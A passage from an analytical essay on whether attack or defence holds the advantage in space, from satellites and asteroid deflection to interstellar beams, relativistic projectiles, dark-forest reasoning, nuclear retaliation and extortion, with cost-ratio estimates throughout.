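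Disease is a poor tool for conquest, however. It can't hold territory and may spread to the attacker's own people, so an agent loses little by refusing to use it. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and most states joined a treaty banning them in the following decades. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly ran a huge program. The United States does not seem to have lost any power through its restraint, though it also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The danger to a non-aggressor comes mainly from attackers who want to kill and don't care whether they gain anything by it.

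### Satellites

Military planners commonly believe that attack has the advantage in orbit. Townsend (2020) disagrees in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, but he details the physical reasons for their view. A satellite follows a predictable path and has nothing to hide behind. If it leaves its orbit to escape, it can no longer do its job, so the attacker succeeds just by threatening it. Each kilogram of protection leaves a kilogram less for useful equipment. Many military satellites take almost a decade to design and stay up for 10 to 15 years, so an attacker's weapon is nearly always newer than its target.

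Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that these problems are getting worse. More states and companies now track objects in orbit and share their data, so satellites are harder to hide. The cost of launching a kilogram on a large American rocket fell from $11,600 in 2004 to $1,500 in 2018, which makes it easier to put weapons in orbit as well as replacement satellites. Repair craft add to the suspicion. In 2021, a Chinese spacecraft towed away a dead Chinese satellite, and it could presumably do the same to a working American one.

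Goodman also compares the cost of attacking satellite systems with the cost of the systems themselves. In 2008, the United States spent $40–60 million shooting down one of its own failed satellites, which was worth hundreds of millions. He calls this a ratio of 1 to 4 in the attacker's favor. A $420 radio can jam GPS for a nearby drone, and jamming it at militarily useful ranges takes tens of thousands of dollars. The 24 satellites needed for worldwide service would cost about $11.9 billion.

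These figures compare the cost of an attack with the price of its target, so they aren't cost ratios. The contents of a bank vault may be worth a thousand times the price of a burglar's drill, however hard the vault is to break into. The jamming example also compares the cost of a local effect with the price of a worldwide system. A jammer doesn't damage the satellites, and GPS works again once someone finds and destroys the jammer.

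If an owner protects a satellite's service by launching replacements, the price of the replacements is a cost of defense. Townsend measures the balance this way, by what it takes to keep a capability going under attack. He concludes that attack has a strong advantage against a single satellite. Against a constellation, a group of satellites that work together, he thinks the balance is roughly even and depends on how many there are and how easily the owner can replace them. He gives defense a slight advantage when the attacker wants to stop a whole country from using space, because the country can quickly move its signals to other satellites, many of which are commercial or foreign. Hitting one of those may bring another country into the war.

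Van Son applied this reasoning to Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, which Ukraine has relied on since Russia's invasion in 2022. He estimated that each satellite cost $1.84 million to build and launch, while a missile of the kind used in 2008 cost $9.5 million. Combining his prices with Goodman's shows how much depends on the target:

| Target | Cost of attack | Cost of replacement | Ratio |
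|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite destroyed in 2008 | About $50 million | At least $200 million | 0.25 or less |
| One Starlink satellite, counting only the missile | $9.5 million | $1.84 million | 5 |
| One Starlink satellite, counting the whole 2008 operation | About $50 million | $1.84 million | 27 |

The last two rows probably overstate the defender's advantage. The United States built that missile to stop other missiles, and a state that expected to fight constellations would design something cheaper. If it could turn a $1.84 million satellite into a weapon that destroys one target, the ratio would be 1, and if the weapon could destroy five, the ratio would fall to 0.2.

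An attacker may also be able to disable many satellites at once. In 1962, an American nuclear test in space left radiation that damaged several satellites, and in 2024 American officials became alarmed about a suspected Russian plan to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. At Van Son's price, a constellation of 12,000 satellites is worth $22 billion, so one weapon that disabled half of them would do $11 billion of damage. The weapon would probably harm the attacker's own satellites too, but this matters less to a state that has few.

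Not every satellite can be small and cheap. Goodman points out that some military tasks don't suit large constellations. Townsend accepts that missile-warning satellites are still irreplaceable, and thinks their best protection is that attacking them could start a nuclear war.

The argument for defense is therefore convincing for communications and much photography of the ground, but not for all uses of orbit. A peaceful state can improve its position without threatening anyone by spreading its services over many satellites. Giving up the first strike could still put it at a serious disadvantage if both sides rely on a few large satellites, because the side that loses them may be able to observe much less for the rest of the war.

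*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) recommends answering an attack in orbit with an immediate counterattack. On Earth, defenders benefit from nearby supplies, hiding places and fortified positions, and invaders usually weaken as they advance. Kleitz argues that defenders lose those benefits in orbit and that attackers weaken less. A non-aggressor could counterattack immediately, but only with weapons that can survive the first blow. Those weapons would look much like an aggressor's, which would put the non-aggressor in the position Jervis thought worst for a peaceful state.

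Townsend expects far greater danger if states deploy weapons in orbit that can strike the ground. These weapons could strike with little warning and would be easy to destroy, so in a crisis each side might feel it had to use its own before the other side destroyed them.

### Asteroids and the case against settling space

The political scientist Daniel Deudney extended this kind of worry to the whole solar system in *Dark Skies* (2020). He argued that settling space would more likely make a catastrophe worse or more probable than make humanity safer by spreading it out, as space enthusiasts often hope. He counts long-range missiles as space weapons because they pass through space, and so regards a faster route to nuclear war as one of the space age's main results so far.

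In Deudney's account, settlers on different worlds would grow apart in culture and eventually in biology, and would have less reason to care about one another. No government would have authority over all of them. A large war on Earth would ruin the atmosphere that its nations share, but it would not harm the air in a colony on Mars. Every world that could move large masses around the solar system could also devastate another. He therefore recommended putting off settlement, perhaps for a very long time, and using space mainly to protect Earth and support arms control.

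In 1994, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that anyone able to deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also direct a harmless one toward it. Harmless asteroids are much more common. If asteroids cross Earth's neighborhood at random, about 250 pass within 100,000 kilometers of its center for each one that hits, ignoring the pull of Earth's gravity. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometers wide will hit in the next century at about 1 in 120,000. If the chance of someone deliberately causing such an impact were higher than that, the ability to deflect asteroids would do more harm than good. Sagan and Ostro advised astronomers to keep looking for dangerous asteroids but not to build the means of deflecting them until there was a need.

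Suppose a stony asteroid 300 meters wide, with a mass of about 35 million tonnes, will pass 100,000 kilometers from Earth's center in ten years. If it hit at 20 kilometers per second, it would release about 1,700 megatons of energy, 34 times as much as the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. To turn the miss into a hit, an aggressor would have to change the asteroid's velocity by 32 centimeters per second, if we treat the change of course as a steady sideways drift.

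In 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft struck an asteroid about half as wide as the one the aggressor would use, and changed its speed by a little under 3 millimeters per second. Diverting the larger asteroid would take roughly a thousand such collisions, or a smaller number of nuclear explosions. A thousand spacecraft like DART would supply less than two millionths of the energy released at impact, because the asteroid already has the rest.

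A defender has to move the asteroid only one Earth radius, about 6,400 kilometers, to turn a direct hit into a miss. If both sides use the same technology, and their costs rise in proportion to the change of speed, then

cost ratio = (distance the attacker must move it / Earth's radius) × (defender's warning time / attacker's lead time)

| Warning | Change of speed the defender needs | Cost ratio |
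|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 cm per second | 16 |
| 1 year | 20 cm per second | 1.6 |
| 1 month | 2.4 m per second | 0.13 |

Defense takes less effort than attack as long as the defender has at least eight months' warning. An attacker can improve its odds by choosing an asteroid that would have passed closer, or by pushing again after the defender has responded. The table also assumes that the defender can act at once. If the defender needs two years to build and launch its spacecraft, one year's warning is too short. It could keep spacecraft ready, but then it would have the capability that Sagan and Ostro feared, and its neighbors could rely only on its promise not to misuse it.

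Good detection is therefore the most important reply to the asteroid argument. Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer wide and can calculate their paths decades ahead, so they would notice if one changed course. A state with nuclear missiles would also have little use for a weapon that takes ten years to arrive and that everyone can see coming. But many 300-meter asteroids remain undiscovered, and objects approaching from the direction of the Sun are hard to see with telescopes. In 2013, a rock about 20 meters wide came from that direction, exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people. An aggressor might also pass off its attack as a mining accident or a natural impact, so the victim would not know whom to retaliate against.

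Distance also gives defenders warning of other weapons. A missile can cross between continents in half an hour, but at 20 kilometers per second it would take nearly three months to cover the distance from Earth to the Sun. Its engine would be bright while running, and anything warm stands out against the cold of space. A defender would have time to prepare its defenses or launch a counterattack, so striking first would gain less than on Earth.

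The other common reply is that settlement spreads people out. A civilization with a thousand space habitats would lose a thousandth of them to one successful attack. Asteroids would be nearly useless against habitats, because a habitat 10 kilometers wide could avoid a rock detected a day ahead by moving at 12 centimeters per second, which a planet cannot do. But guided weapons could follow a habitat, and its walls would be much easier to break than a planet's crust.

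Deudney could accept all of this and still object that dispersal increases the number of parties able to start a war, even as it makes any one war less likely to kill everyone. Earth would remain the largest and least movable target in the solar system, with nearly all of humanity on it for centuries. His argument is strongest for that period and weaker as a case for never settling space, because both of his critics' replies get stronger as people spread farther apart.

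### What carries over to longer distances

We can infer almost nothing about distant conflicts from the prices in these examples. A technologically mature civilization would not pay 2008 prices for missiles, and it might have fixed nearly every flaw in its software. It could also refuse to run any program that arrived from another star. Disease would threaten only members who still had biological bodies.

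The importance of replacement should carry over better. An owner that can rebuild faster than its enemy can destroy is hard to defeat, whether it owns satellites or solar systems, provided that no single weapon can reach everything at once. The importance of having enough warning to respond should also carry over, but greater distances may not always provide it. If a weapon travels at 20 kilometers per second, ten times the distance gives ten times the warning, but one moving at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the first sign of its launch.

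A non-aggressor also has to survive until it can benefit from those distances. For now, everything it owns is on one planet, within reach of every weapon described above. If it had a 10% chance of ruin in each century and needed five centuries to spread out, it would have a 59% chance of surviving that long. An aggressor on the same planet would face many of the same dangers, so not all of this risk comes from refusing aggression.

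Restraint may matter most just before defense becomes easier. Suppose a holding worth 100 has defenses of 10, and the cost ratio is 2 today but will be 20 once its owner has settled other worlds. A rival can take the holding for 20 now but would have to spend 200 later, so it has good reason to attack before the settlers leave. Fearon found the same motive for preventive war in declining states. A non-aggressor forgoes a gain of 80 each time a neighbor in this position is about to leave. To be safe, it would also have to raise its own defenses from 10 to 50 until its settlements were established, after which 5 would be enough.

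## War between stars and between galaxies

The rise in the cost ratio from 2 to 20 was an assumption that depends on distance protecting settlers. In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published a detailed argument that distance would protect them. Rob Wiblin presented the argument in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization.

Millidge imagined a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are about 2.5 million light-years apart. In his scenario, nothing travels faster than light, and each galaxy belongs to one technologically mature civilization that surrounds its stars with Dyson spheres, swarms of collectors that capture most of a star's light. Millidge concluded that an attacker would need far more energy and matter than a prepared defender. He is not a physicist and warned that he might have some details wrong. Some are wrong, but some corrections favor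 the attacker and others favor the defender.

Other people are just as confident of the opposite view. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2020) describes fans of technically realistic science fiction who expect ships to fight at extreme range, with weapons so accurate that no real defense is possible. Much of the disagreement may be about range, because a laser that nobody could dodge from a thousand kilometers away might be easy to dodge from four light-years away.

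### Beams

A civilization with Dyson spheres could use them to power lasers. Millidge supposed that a galaxy's lasers could together deliver 10³⁵ watts to one place, about the output of 260 million Suns. Tearing Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the lasers could do it in about two milliseconds. (Millidge and Wiblin both say it would take microseconds.) There would be no warning, because no signal could arrive before the laser light.

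But laser beams spread. At best,

spot radius = 1.22 × wavelength × distance / aperture

where the aperture is the width of the mirror that sends the beam. With a wavelength of one micrometer and a mirror 1,000 kilometers wide, the spot at Andromeda's distance has a radius of about 0.2 astronomical units (AU), or 29 million kilometers. One AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun. Millidge expected a spot a few hundred kilometers across from mirrors thousands of kilometers wide. A spot with a radius of 300 kilometers would take a mirror 96 million kilometers wide.

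The required mirror width shrinks in proportion to the wavelength. X-rays with a wavelength of one nanometer would need a mirror only 96,000 kilometers wide, but its surface would have to be accurate to less than a nanometer. The attacker could also coordinate many small mirrors to act as one large one, but if there are gaps between them, much of the light misses the central spot. An array whose mirrors fill 1% of its area puts roughly 1% of its power there.

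Even a wide beam endangers planets. If enough 1,000-kilometer mirrors in Andromeda sent the entire output of one sunlike star toward Earth, they would light it about 90 times as brightly as the Sun does. The full 10³⁵ watts would tear Earth apart within a day. A wide beam is also easier to aim, so Millidge's claim that anything on a predictable path is a sitting target still holds after the correction.

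A target that moves unpredictably is much harder to hit. An attacker at the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, sees a habitat as it was 4.2 years ago, and its beam takes another 4.2 years to arrive. If the habitat changes its velocity by 1 meter per second just after the light leaves, it will be about 265,000 kilometers from where the attacker expected. The habitat can change its velocity by that much by ejecting a ten-thousandth of its mass at 10 kilometers per second.

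To be sure of hitting the habitat, the attacker has to cover every place it might be:

energy needed = dose per square meter × π × (change in velocity × delay)²

The table assumes a dose of 10 billion joules per square meter, enough to melt through about a meter of steel.

| | From the nearest star | From Andromeda |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 8.4 years | 5 million years |
| Distance moved at 1 meter per second | 265,000 km | About 1,050 AU |
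| Spot radius with a 1,000 km mirror | 48 km | 0.2 AU |
| Energy needed to cover one habitat's possible positions | 6 seconds of the Sun's output | 65,000 years of the Sun's output |

The mirror's width doesn't appear in the formula, because a narrow beam needs more shots and a wide beam needs longer ones. Millidge's mistake about beam spread therefore doesn't affect his case for mobile habitats. A habitat that changes its velocity ten times as much uses about ten times the fuel, but the attacker then needs a hundred times the energy.

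Millidge recommended dismantling stars for their hydrogen and living in billions of habitats that carry their own fuel and change course at random. He compared attacking such a civilization to trying "to punch holes in a fog". The comparison fits an attack from Andromeda's distance, because even an attacker with 10³⁵ watts would need about two billion years to give the whole disk of the Milky Way that dose once.

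They support him much less between neighboring stars. With the Sun's full output, an attacker could give that dose to everything within 10 AU of the nearest star in about six years, without knowing where any habitat was. Covering everything within 1,000 AU would take 58,000 years. Mobile habitats can therefore still protect a civilization at this range, but only if they stay far from their star.

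Millidge also suggested sheltering important structures behind black holes. A black hole would be a poor shield because its gravity bends passing light and concentrates it behind the hole.

### Relativistic projectiles

An attacker can use fresher information if its weapon carries sensors and an engine. With these, a relativistic projectile (an object thrown at a large fraction of the speed of light that destroys by impact alone) can detect targets as it approaches and adjust its course until it hits one.

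A projectile travels slower than light, so a defender who sees the launch has some warning. If the projectile travels D light-years at 0.9 of light speed, the light from the launch arrives after D years and the projectile after D/0.9 years, which gives the defender D/9 years of warning.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Most warning from Andromeda | Most warning from the nearest star | Energy per kilogram |
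|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 280,000 years | 5.6 months | 28 megatons |
| 0.99 | 25,000 years | 15 days | 130 megatons |
| 0.999 | 2,500 years | 37 hours | 460 megatons |

An attacker can thus give its target less warning by using more energy to travel faster. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 of light speed takes nearly five times as much energy and cuts the warning time by more than 90%.

The defender may also miss the launch, which could look like ordinary industrial activity. Millidge thought the defender would have more chances to notice the projectile in flight, since almost nothing natural of that size moves so fast. Inside a galaxy, the projectile runs into thin gas. At one atom per cubic centimeter, a projectile several meters thick would absorb about 50 kilowatts per square meter of its front, enough to heat it to several hundred degrees. Most of the atoms would pass through a small pellet, so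 it would stay cooler and be harder to see.

The defender only needs to push a large projectile off course, not destroy it. Suppose a projectile at 0.9 of light speed is heading for the center of an Earth-sized planet, and the defender wants to shift its path by 10,000 kilometers. By the time the defender sees the projectile, it has covered 90% of the distance, and the defender's laser still has to reach it.

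| Distance at which the defender sees it | Time until impact | Time left when the laser first reaches it | Sideways speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 light-hour | 6.7 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 48 km per second |
| 1 light-day | 2.7 hours | 84 minutes | 2 km per second |
| 1 light-month | 3.3 days | 42 hours | 66 m per second |
| 1 light-year | 41 days | 21 days | 5 m per second |

If the projectile is a light-day away, the defender could push it off course by using a laser to boil off about a third of it. Even if 99% of the laser's energy were wasted, this would take less than a ten-millionth of the energy the attacker used to launch the projectile. At a light-hour, a push would not be enough. The projectile can also steer back toward its target, so the defender should start by destroying its sensors and engine.

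The attacker's best reply is to break the projectile into pieces shortly before it arrives. A gram at 0.9 of light speed carries the energy of 28 kilotons of TNT, nearly twice that of the Hiroshima bomb. Suppose the defender sees a gram of iron a light-hour away and vaporizes it with a laser that uses a mirror one kilometer wide. Most of the beam misses such a small object, so the shot takes about 4 trillion joules. The attacker used about 116 trillion joules to accelerate the pellet, roughly 30 times as much.

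If the pellets weigh a milligram each, the ratio falls to 0.3, and shooting them one at a time takes more energy than launching them. The defender can raise the ratio a hundredfold with a mirror ten times as wide, and one shot may catch several pellets. Millidge proposed placing clouds of dust along likely routes, which could stop small grains without anyone having to find them. With plenty of warning, defense probably keeps an advantage against projectiles, but a far smaller one than the case of a single large projectile implies.

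### Invasion fleets

Beams and projectiles can destroy a civilization's property but can't take it over. An attacker that wants resources eventually has to send machines that can stop, survive and build.

Stopping a ship is harder than launching it, because lasers at home can push it up to speed but nobody at the destination will help it slow down. If it brakes with a rocket, it has to carry the fuel all the way. The table assumes an engine with an exhaust speed of a tenth of light speed, far beyond any engine that exists today.

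| Cruising speed, as a share of light speed | Tonnes launched for each tonne that stops | Most warning from the nearest star |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 38 years |
| 0.5 | 240 | 4.2 years |
| 0.9 | 2.5 million | 5.6 months |

A perfect engine that turned matter into light would need only 4.4 tonnes at 90% of light speed. A ship could also brake without fuel by dragging a magnetic field through the thin gas between stars.

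Either way, the ship has to shed its kinetic energy, and Millidge argued that this would reveal it. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), he described a braking ship's exhaust as a gigantic beacon pointing at the people the ship came to attack, and noted that magnetic braking would also make the ship glow.

The beacon's brightness depends on the ship's mass. A 1,000-tonne ship that spends a thousand years slowing from 0.9 of light speed gives off nearly 4 trillion watts. If it emits that power as infrared light, a telescope one kilometer wide and a light-year away would collect about 13,000 photons a second. From a one-kilogram probe slowing at the same rate, the telescope would collect about one photon every 77 seconds. Millidge's argument is therefore convincing for a fleet of large ships but weak for a tiny probe.

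A fleet that arrives has to fight a defender with factories, fuel and lasers nearby, while its supplies may be millions of years away. Millidge and Wiblin therefore expected invasion to come only after long bombardment, which would destroy much of what the attacker hoped to gain and increase the resources needed to conquer it.

### Testing the premises

Millidge assumed that both sides were about equally strong. A civilization that has settled only a few stars could lose to one with a whole galaxy even if attack took far more resources than defense.

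He also assumed a prepared defender, and preparation may reduce a defender's output. Wiblin described mobile habitats as somewhat less efficient than orderly Dyson spheres. Millidge added that scattering a civilization slows its thinking, because signals take longer to travel between its parts. As with fortifications, a rival that faces only a non-aggressor can avoid these losses by staying close to its stars. If scattering reduces output by 10%, the non-aggressor ends up with 47% of the total instead of half. If it halves output, the non-aggressor gets a third.

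The threat of retaliation doesn't deter much between galaxies. If Andromeda fired on the Milky Way, the reply would arrive at least five million years after the first shot. The attacker could keep its efficient, vulnerable structures until it fired, then use the wait to move. Between neighboring stars it would have only 8.4 years, so the threat would matter much more.

Hidden self-replicating probes could weaken the defense from inside. A probe that landed unnoticed could build copies of itself and eventually lasers, which would be only light-hours from their targets. With enough material, a one-kilogram probe and its copies would reach the mass of Earth in about 82 years if their total mass doubled every year. A guard 1,000 light-years away would learn of this growth far too late, so every region would need its own guards. Wiblin acknowledged that the system would have to work almost perfectly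 during a bombardment. An attacker might also have planted its probes before the defender had any guards.

Such a defense resembles the long border in Garfinkel and Dafoe's work, where even one gap can be disastrous. A mature civilization might have enough resources to post guards everywhere, but one that is still spreading probably doesn't.

Unknown physics could overturn any of these conclusions. If wormholes were possible, an attacker might carry one end across space in a small probe and then send an army through. A wormhole might help the defender just as much, by letting it move forces instantly to wherever it was attacked. Millidge also set aside hacking, persuasion, diplomacy and alliances, though he expected hacking to favor the defender in the long run.

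### The 80% estimate

Carlsmith's talk led to an exchange about whether war in space favors defense. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defense has the advantage in most respects. He thought leaving power-maximizers unconstrained might therefore lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

When another commenter asked for his reasons, Greenblatt answered that things in space are far apart and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources. He argued that whoever reaches some resources first can protect them using a small fraction of them, unless an attacker uses far more. By defense dominance he meant this advantage in holding resources against others who want them, so he treated vacuum decay, which gains nobody any resources, as a separate problem.

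He also gave the main counterargument, that the most efficient large structures may be soft targets because they can't change position fast enough. The collectors in a Dyson sphere, for example, can move around but have to stay near the star. By the earlier calculation, an attacker at the nearest star, using one star's output, could melt a meter of steel anywhere within 1 AU of its neighbor in about three weeks, and millimeter-thick collectors in half an hour. An attacker in Andromeda with 10³⁵ watts could deliver enough energy to melt a meter of steel throughout the same space around each of 100 billion stars in about 22 years.

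A civilization that wants to be safe may therefore have to stop relying on starlight. Over a very long time it may not lose much by doing so, since a star like the Sun uses only about a tenth of its hydrogen during its stable life, and habitats could use the rest. But giving up starlight would be a greater loss for a civilization that wants to grow quickly, and a rival that felt safe from attack could keep using it.

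Greenblatt's estimate was a brief judgment in a comment, and one skeptical reader suggested withdrawing it unless he was willing to defend it. We can still use the earlier model of two equal agents to see what the estimate would imply. In that model, refusing to attack reduced an agent's share by 2 percentage points at a cost ratio of 20, and by 28 points at 0.5. If those ratios have chances of 80% and 20%, the expected loss is 7.2 points, and more than three quarters of it comes from the less likely case, in which defense doesn't win.

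The 80% figure also covers very different situations. It seems too low for two prepared civilizations in separate galaxies, unless unknown physics helps the attacker, and too high for young settlements around neighboring stars, where even Millidge thought defense had only a small advantage.

### War among diverging settlements

Space settlements would at first be close to one another. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that spreading through space would probably lead to catastrophic wars among settlements. The legal scholar John Danaher sets out the argument in his essay *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018).

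Like Deudney, Torres expected settlers to grow apart, even into separate species, with no government over them all. Torres applied Hobbes's view that people without a common authority fight for gain, safety and reputation, and doubted that anyone could create such an authority between the stars, because messages would take years or centuries. Torres also expected weapons such as "sun guns", which focus a star's light on a distant target, to become powerful enough to make deterrence unreliable.

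Some states on Earth keep the peace through trade or shared democracy, but Torres saw no guarantee that distant settlements would have either. One settlement might come to believe it should end all suffering by killing every creature that can suffer. In an essay for Nautilus, Torres concluded that settling space could make human extinction more likely, and the academic article recommended delaying settlement as long as possible.

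The argument that conquest would be unprofitable does not fully answer Torres, because settlers who wanted to end all suffering would not care about profit. They could use beams effectively against anyone who still lived on planets.

The number of pairs that could go to war also grows quickly with the number of settlements. A thousand settlements form 499,500 pairs. If each pair has a one in a million chance of going to war in a given century, there is about a 39% chance of at least one war. But if a war destroyed only the two settlements fighting it, the other 998 would survive. The extinction Torres fears would require a weapon that can reach every settlement, or a war that draws them all in. *Space settlement and the time of perils* makes a related reply, granting that most settlements might be vulnerable but questioning whether all would be.

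Danaher doubted that isolation would cause war at all. Hobbes's contestants fight because they want the same things and live within reach of one another. Settlements 200 light-years apart might share no resources and have little reason to care what the others do. He also objected to treating a barely plausible disaster as a reason to give up settlement. Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, called Torres's Hobbesian picture largely flawed and warned that taking it too seriously could prevent people from flourishing in space.

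Danaher's reply works best for settlers who want only what they already have. A power-maximizer 200 light-years away would want its neighbors' resources however little it had in common with them. Whether it attacked would depend on the cost ratio, so the arguments of Torres and Millidge conflict less than they seem to. Torres gives reasons why settlements might want to fight, while Millidge gives reasons why an attacker seeking profit would usually fail. Neither rules out a long early period in which settlements are close together, poorly defended and already strangers to one another.

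### The dark forest

Civilizations that have never met may have an even stronger reason to attack. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), a character reasons that every civilization wants to survive and tends to grow, while the amount of matter stays the same. No civilization can be sure what another intends, or what the other thinks it intends. A primitive neighbor may also advance suddenly and become dangerous before anyone can respond. The character concludes that the safest policy is to stay hidden and destroy any civilization that reveals itself. Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski had used similar reasoning in the novel *The Killing Star* (1995), in which relativistic projectiles devastate Earth.

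Schelling's fear of surprise attack also applies between stars, but the usual remedies aren't available. Two rivals on Earth can inspect each other's weapons and talk within minutes. A civilization that sent a question to another 100 light-years away would wait 200 years for an answer, and would reveal its position by asking. An agent's non-aggression principle can't reassure strangers who have never heard of it, so the agent gets none of the benefit of a promise that others believe.

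But destroying a neighbor is safe only if the attack succeeds. Let h be the chance that the neighbor would later destroy the agent if left alone, p the chance that a first strike eliminates the neighbor, and k the chance that a surviving neighbor destroys the agent in return. Suppose a successful strike removes the danger completely. An agent that cares only about survival does better to strike if

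(1 − p) × k < h

If k is 50% and p is 90%, striking is safer whenever h is above 5%. If the neighbor has scattered and p is only 10%, striking is safer only when h is above 45%. Dark forest reasoning therefore makes a much stronger case for striking a civilization on one planet than for striking Millidge's mobile habitats.

Delay makes success harder to predict. A beam sent to a planet 100 light-years away arrives 200 years after the light the attacker saw left that planet. In the roughly 200 years since the first public steam railway opened, people have learned to land spacecraft on other planets. By the time the beam arrived, the inhabitants might have scattered, and the survivors could trace the beam back toward its source. Proponents reply that rapid progress is why an attacker should strike at the first sign of life, before a civilization exists that could scatter.

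Earth's survival is some evidence against attackers who destroy life wherever they detect it. Wiblin argued that a mature civilization nearby could have detected life here long ago, and that nobody has destroyed it in a billion years. If the danger had been constant, the chance of an attack in the next thousand years would be roughly one in a million. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to consider the question if an attack had succeeded. We also can't infer much from it about attackers who wait for signs of technology. People have sent out strong radio signals for only about a century, so an attack prompted by those signals could not yet have reached Earth from more than about 50 light-years away.

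A non-aggressor accepts the risk h from every young civilization it finds. It can reduce that risk by making itself hard to eliminate, which also gives strangers less reason to attack it. Wiblin thought humanity could almost certainly place backups of its civilization in random orbits around the Sun within a thousand years. The backups would be hard to find from a distant galaxy, but an attacker at the nearest star could sweep the inner solar system. They would therefore be safer much farther out.

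## Weapons that destroy without conquering

Backups scattered far from the Sun could keep a civilization alive even if it could not stop any attack on its planets. Similarly, no nuclear-armed state can stop a large missile attack on its cities, but several hide enough weapons, mostly in submarines, that some would survive one. This gives them secure retaliation, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage even after a rival strikes first.

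### Retaliation in place of defense

Jervis, like Van Evera, argued that a secure ability to retaliate protects territory much as a strong defense would, because it makes conquest self-defeating. Both sides can be safe at once, neither has to match every weapon the other builds, and neither gains by striking first in a crisis. Jervis estimated that the United States was spending less than 1% of its national product on deterring a direct attack.

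A retaliatory force is affordable partly because each weapon can be quite vulnerable. If a state has 100 launchers in different places, each with only a 5% chance of surviving a first strike, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one survives. With ten launchers, the chance is 40%. These figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', so they would be far too high if the attacker learned to track every submarine.

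Retaliation deters a calculating attacker only if the expected damage exceeds the expected gain. Suppose the fighting would ruin most of a holding, leaving a conqueror only 30 units of resources to gain, and the owner's surviving weapons could destroy 80 units of the conqueror's own. The attacker loses on average if the chance of retaliation is above 37.5%. If the conqueror could take the holding intact and gain 100 units, even certain retaliation would leave it 20 ahead. Human leaders would be unlikely to accept that trade, because they don't regard the death of most of their people as just a loss of resources. A power-maximizer might accept it, so deterring one could require the ability to destroy more than it stands to gain.

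China's history suggests that an agent may lose little by giving up the nuclear first strike. China has promised since its first test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it had at most a few hundred warheads while the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands, yet it still became the world's second-largest economy. But China did not give up conventional attacks, as its 1979 invasion of Vietnam shows, and its rivals have never been sure that it would keep its nuclear promise.

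A secure ability to retaliate does not deter every attack. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, and Britain took the islands back without using those weapons. A non-aggressor therefore still needs conventional forces to protect anything too small to justify a nuclear war.

### Whether the principle allows retaliation

A pacifist who rejects all force cannot sincerely threaten to retaliate. An agent that keeps the non-aggression principle may strike back at whoever attacked it, but a missile aimed at a city mostly kills people who attacked nobody. On Nozick's view, those people keep their rights despite their government's crime. Killing the city's residents also may not save anyone once the attacker's missiles have landed.

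The philosopher Gregory Kavka examined this problem in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). If sincerely intending to retaliate is the only way to prevent a nuclear war, it seems right to form that intention, even though carrying it out would be wrong. But a good person may be unable to intend something she knows she will have every reason not to do. In 1983, America's Catholic bishops condemned any attack on cities but accepted keeping nuclear weapons as a deterrent while working toward disarmament.

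An agent with these scruples could bluff. In the example above, its rival only has to believe there is a 37.5% chance of retaliation, and few rivals would be confident that a government whose cities had just burned would do nothing. But if the officers in charge of the missiles know it is a bluff, one of them may reveal it, and if they don't know, they may fire.

The agent could instead aim only at the attacker's armed forces. But an aggressor planning a first strike would also want missiles accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos. Jervis observed that secure retaliation reverses the usual meaning of offensive and defensive weapons. A missile that can hit only cities poses no threat to a rival that doesn't attack, while one that can destroy the rival's missiles may leave it unable to retaliate. The weapons that would spare the most civilians would therefore alarm a rival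 most. The agent could partly avoid this problem by aiming at ports, air bases and armies in the field. The moral difficulty would also be smaller if the attacker were a single machine with no civilians.

### When refusing to pay is credible

The owner of a weapon that can destroy a holding can also profit by threatening to use it. Suppose an extorter demands 20 from the owner of a holding worth 100. If the owner refuses, carrying out the threat would use up 5 of the extorter's resources and gain it nothing, so an extorter that cares only about resources would give up. The holding's owner should refuse if it thinks refusing carries less than a 20% chance of losing the holding.

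The extorter can try to remove that doubt, perhaps by building a machine that attacks automatically unless the payment arrives. The owner then does better to pay. But if everyone already knew that the owner never pays, the extorter would just waste its 5. Much therefore depends on who visibly commits first.

We can calculate how often victims must give in for extortion to benefit the extorter, assuming it always carries out its threat when they refuse. In the second row below, the victim can retaliate and destroy another 75. The third row is Christiano's case, in which an agent with 1% of the world's resources threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half.

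| Threat | Extorter's gain if the victim pays | Extorter's loss if the victim refuses | How often victims must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim cannot retaliate | 20 | 5 | Over 20% |
| Victim can retaliate | 20 | 80 | Over 80% |
| Small agent threatens everything | 49 | 1 | Over 2% |

Secure retaliation makes a refusal much more credible, because the extorter loses so much by going ahead. A refusal is also more credible if the owner faces several possible extorters. Paying 20 to each of five would leave the owner with nothing, so it has good reason to refuse the first one openly. A refusal is harder to believe if there is only one extorter, that extorter has already committed itself, and the owner would lose everything.

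Retaliation is useless in Christiano's case because nothing would be left to retaliate against. The majority should still refuse if it thinks the chance of destruction is below about 49%, but the extorter has so little to lose that it may as well try. Large agents have the least to gain from making such a threat and the most to lose from receiving one.

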